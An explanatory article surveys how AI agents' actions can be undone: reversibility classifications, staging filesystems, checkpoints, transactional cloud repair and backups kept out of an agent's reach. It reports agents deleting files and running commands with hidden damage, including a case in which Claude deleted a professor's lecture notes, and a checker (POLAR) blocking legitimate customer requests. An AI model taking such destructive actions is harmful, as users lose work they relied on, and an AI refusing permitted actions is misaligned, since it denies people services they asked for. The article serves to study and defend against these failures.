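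*UndoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents recover from failures, classifies some professional tasks in a similar way. Tagging a new software release in Git is reversible, switching customers to a new version of a service is compensable, and paging an engineer in an emergency is irreversible. It also lists an international bank transfer as compensable, though Zhai and colleagues treat a settled payment as irreversible. Both can be right, because undoing a transfer depends on whether the money has arrived and whether the recipient will return it.

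Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. If six of an agent's eight tools qualify, the ratio is 0.75. They conclude that at least a quarter of the agent's actions, on average, would cause a loss that it couldn't avoid if the user changed their mind. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent might read 39 files and send one email, in which case only one of its 40 actions is irreversible, though that could be the only one anyone regrets.

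Their practical advice is more convincing. They recommend that developers build tools that can undo their own effects and leave irreversible steps until last, because even a model good enough to avoid sending most bad emails can't recall one it has sent. For example, an agent could prepare 200 invoices and send them only after the user has checked them.

### How YoloFS holds changes back

YoloFS, the filesystem that asks the user before a program opens a sensitive file, also keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues describe how it works:

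1. The harness runs each command inside YoloFS, so every attempt to read or change a file passes through it, whichever program makes the attempt.
2. When a command changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the new version under the usual name.
3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
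4. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also go forward again if returning was a mistake.
5. When the agent has finished, the user reviews the remaining changes, then commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't do either.

Suppose Anna asks an agent to build her program, and the build script also deletes `notes.txt`. YoloFS keeps a map that links each path to its contents. It marks `notes.txt` as absent in this map and records the deletion in a journal, but doesn't touch the real file. The file then appears to be missing to any program the agent runs.

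The agent then sees the deletion in the list of changes. If it returns to the previous snapshot, YoloFS rebuilds the earlier map from the journal and the file reappears. If the agent misses the problem, Anna can still discard the deletion in her review. YoloFS deletes the real file only if she commits the change, and after that she would need a backup to recover it.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight.

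In the other three cases, the agent saw the changes but took them for part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original. Two other programs reset configuration files. YoloFS had held back all these changes, so a user could still have rejected them.

The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. In a large project, one command can change thousands of files. In a separate speed test based on work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS committed more than 100,000 files at the end. This took only 3.5 seconds longer than normal, but nobody would read a list of that many files. Such a system would probably need to show deletions and changes outside the project first.

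In the test on 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed user input an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Codex also averaged 0.4 because its sandbox let it change project files without asking, but the sandbox doesn't hold those changes for review.

### What different kinds of checkpoint restore

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. Git commits are the most familiar kind, but they cover only the files that a project tracks. Some filesystems can return a whole disk to an earlier state, but doing so may also erase work the user has done since.

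Restoring files doesn't restore the programs that were using them. A program may still have a file's old contents in memory, or changes that the rollback has just removed from the disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore restores files and memory together. It freezes the current layer of file changes, starts a new layer on top, and keeps a paused copy of the running program. To go back, it switches to the frozen layer and makes a new running copy from the paused one.

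DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the researchers' measurements, each step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox also does most of the saving while the agent waits for the model to respond. The researchers built it mainly for training agents and for letting them try many solutions to one problem, but quick checkpoints would also help after an accident.

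*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores both the files in an agent's workspace and the agent's context, which is the text the model reads before each step. A stuck agent picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong, and the system adds this note to the restored context.

| Method | What it restores | Measured cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git, with a separate working copy | Tracked project files | 0.1 to 1 second to save or restore | Ignored files, files outside the project, running programs |
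| YoloFS | Any local file the agent changes | Reading and writing within about 2% of normal speed | Running programs, remote services |
| DeltaBox | Files in the task's folder and the agent program's memory | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms on average to restore | Files outside that folder, remote services |
| AgentRewind | Most workspace files and the agent's context | No time or storage cost reported | Some secret and settings files, running programs, remote services |

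The time for Git comes from Dong and colleagues, who also report 1 to 10 seconds for restoring a Docker container. The difference between two milliseconds and ten seconds hardly matters for someone recovering a deleted thesis, but it matters much more for an agent that saves its state after every command.

On 82 long engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In one task, the agent had to preserve six deliberately damaged test files, but a program run with the wrong setting overwrote them with valid ones. An agent without AgentRewind made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Starting from scratch restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs to the rest of the project. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment just before the bad command and kept both the original files and the repairs.

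When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's context but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without any rewinding. The context described an earlier point in the task, while the files still contained later changes. A user who restores files by hand during a session could cause the reverse mismatch, so it would be sensible to tell the agent or start a new session.

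These tasks included automatic checks that showed the agent which requirement it had failed. An agent that has deleted the wrong folder usually gets no such feedback, so it may have no reason to rewind.

### Why changes in the cloud are harder to undo

A database can undo its own recent changes because it controls every write. But an agent's task often involves several independent systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the example of a task that edits local files, adds records to a database, updates configuration files and calls a web service. These systems record versions in different ways, and some don't record them at all.

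Other people also keep using a shared system after the agent's mistake. Suppose an online shop takes a snapshot of its database at 2 p.m., an agent corrupts the price list at 2:05, and someone notices at 3. Restoring the snapshot would fix the prices but erase every order placed since 2 p.m. The shop has to restore only the price list instead, then work out which customers paid the wrong amount. Several agents working at once create the same difficulty, because undoing one agent's work must not undo another's.

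Sometimes it is unclear whether there is anything to undo. In the main *UndoBench* tests, a service makes the requested change, but the connection fails before the agent receives the confirmation. If the agent then repeats a payment request, it may pay twice. Some services prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent sends with the request. If the same code arrives again, the service doesn't make a second payment. Without such a key, the agent has to check the account before trying again.

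*Tracking State Footprints* proposes giving each task an identifier that follows it into every system. A coordinating program could then find all the task's changes, restore a snapshot where one exists and compensate for the rest. This would make repairs much easier, but every service would have to support the identifier, and some actions, such as sending an email, still couldn't be undone.

### Treating an agent's work as a transaction

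In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents that repair cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to fix it, and a fourth undoes the attempt if it fails.

STRATUS gives the service a severity score, a weighted sum of its active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. Before a repair, it records the current state and score. The repairing agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score has risen or the service has crashed, STRATUS reverses the commands, starting with the latest; otherwise it keeps the changes.

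In one of the researchers' examples, the score starts at 15 and a faulty software update raises it to 24 and then 30. STRATUS undoes the update and the score returns to 15. In another, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18, but it then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. A rule that stopped the agent as soon as the score rose would have prevented this repair.

Chen and colleagues prove from these rules that a finished repair can't leave the service with a higher score than it started with. The proof assumes that undoing works perfectly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. STRATUS therefore refuses or replaces actions it can't undo. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The researchers acknowledge that its rules may not catch every destructive action.

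The guarantee also doesn't rule out all harm. Customers can suffer while the score is at 30, even if it later falls. And the score counts only problems that cause alerts, broken guarantees or unhealthy machines. Deleting an old backup might cause none of these, so if the rules didn't block the deletion, STRATUS would keep the change.

In tests with GPT-4o and other models of that generation, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. *SREGym* (2026) tested it with newer models. Success rates for repairs ranged from 40.4% to 78.5% across combinations of agent and model. STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, which the researchers attribute to its ability to undo and retry. With the weaker Kimi K2.5, however, STRATUS had the lowest success rates, which suggests that undoing a bad repair doesn't help much if the model can't find a good one.

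Before an agent takes an action, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether it can be undone. People first write down which tools reverse which others and how completely. POLAR then looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, scores each step from 0 to 1, and uses the lowest score as the overall score. In the main test, POLAR blocked any action that scored below 0.8.

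The researchers tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the models, mostly small ones, did better on the airline tasks, but stronger models often did worse. For example, gpt-oss-120B's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

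The researchers point out that these scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, so it may have been more useful than the scores indicate. But blocking every action that is hard to undo is likely to cause trouble, because customers often want such actions. Someone who asks an airline to cancel a ticket needs the agent to cancel it. Asking for confirmation would suit these cases better than refusing. POLAR has a setting for this, but Kang and colleagues give comparative results only for blocking.

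*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and other records between sessions. Only 27 (about 6%) offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The review searched specifically for work on rollback and similar topics, so the low count is unlikely to be due to overlooking the subject. The figure doesn't apply to tools for undoing changes to files and cloud services, several of which have published measurements.

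### Copies the agent can't reach

Every method so far has to be in place before the agent starts, and most users don't have one. An ordinary backup works with any agent, as long as the agent can't delete it too.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, which he later recovered through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. The files survived in Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach, according to Cross (2026), *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.

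The version history matters because a synchronised folder isn't a backup by itself. When someone deletes a file from the folder, the service normally deletes it from their other devices too, usually within seconds. The notes survived because Dropbox also keeps earlier versions on its own servers for a limited time. An agent with full control of the Dropbox account might have been able to delete those versions as well.

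The developer who lost 48,000 files two months earlier had no recent copy out of the agent's reach. An external drive might not have helped, because an agent with write access can also delete backups on a drive that stays plugged in. Unplugging the drive after each backup prevents this, as long as the user remembers to reconnect it for the next one. A company can have a separate server collect the copies using its own credentials. The agent's machine then stores no password for the backups, so a mistaken command there can't delete them. If the agent's machine has to send the copies itself, its token should allow it to add new copies but not delete or replace old ones.

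Backups also have to be kept long enough for someone to notice the loss. Suppose a company keeps each nightly backup for seven days, and an agent deletes a folder that nobody opens for ten days. By then, none of the backups contain the folder. Also keeping one backup from each month would cost little and could save most of the folder's contents.

### Why an untested backup proves little

A message that a backup has finished shows only that the backup program ran to the end. The copy might be empty, leave out a folder added last year, or need a password that nobody kept. Cowork's zero-byte copies of the legal documents in iCloud would have passed any check of file names alone.

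In 2017, after a GitLab engineer cleared the wrong database directory, the company discovered that its regular database backups had been failing. The backup program's version didn't match the database's, and the warning emails never reached the staff. GitLab recovered most of its data from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier for other work.

Several backups help less than people expect if they can all fail for the same reason. If two backups fail independently, each with a 10% chance, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both depend on the same password and it expires, they fail together, and the second copy adds no protection against this.

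The only convincing test of a backup is to restore the data and use it. For a database, this means loading the backup on a separate machine, checking that the newest records are there and starting the application that needs them. The machine has to be separate because loading last night's copy over the live database would erase everything customers had entered since. Timing the restore is also useful, because a company that can survive an hour without its bookings may not survive two days.
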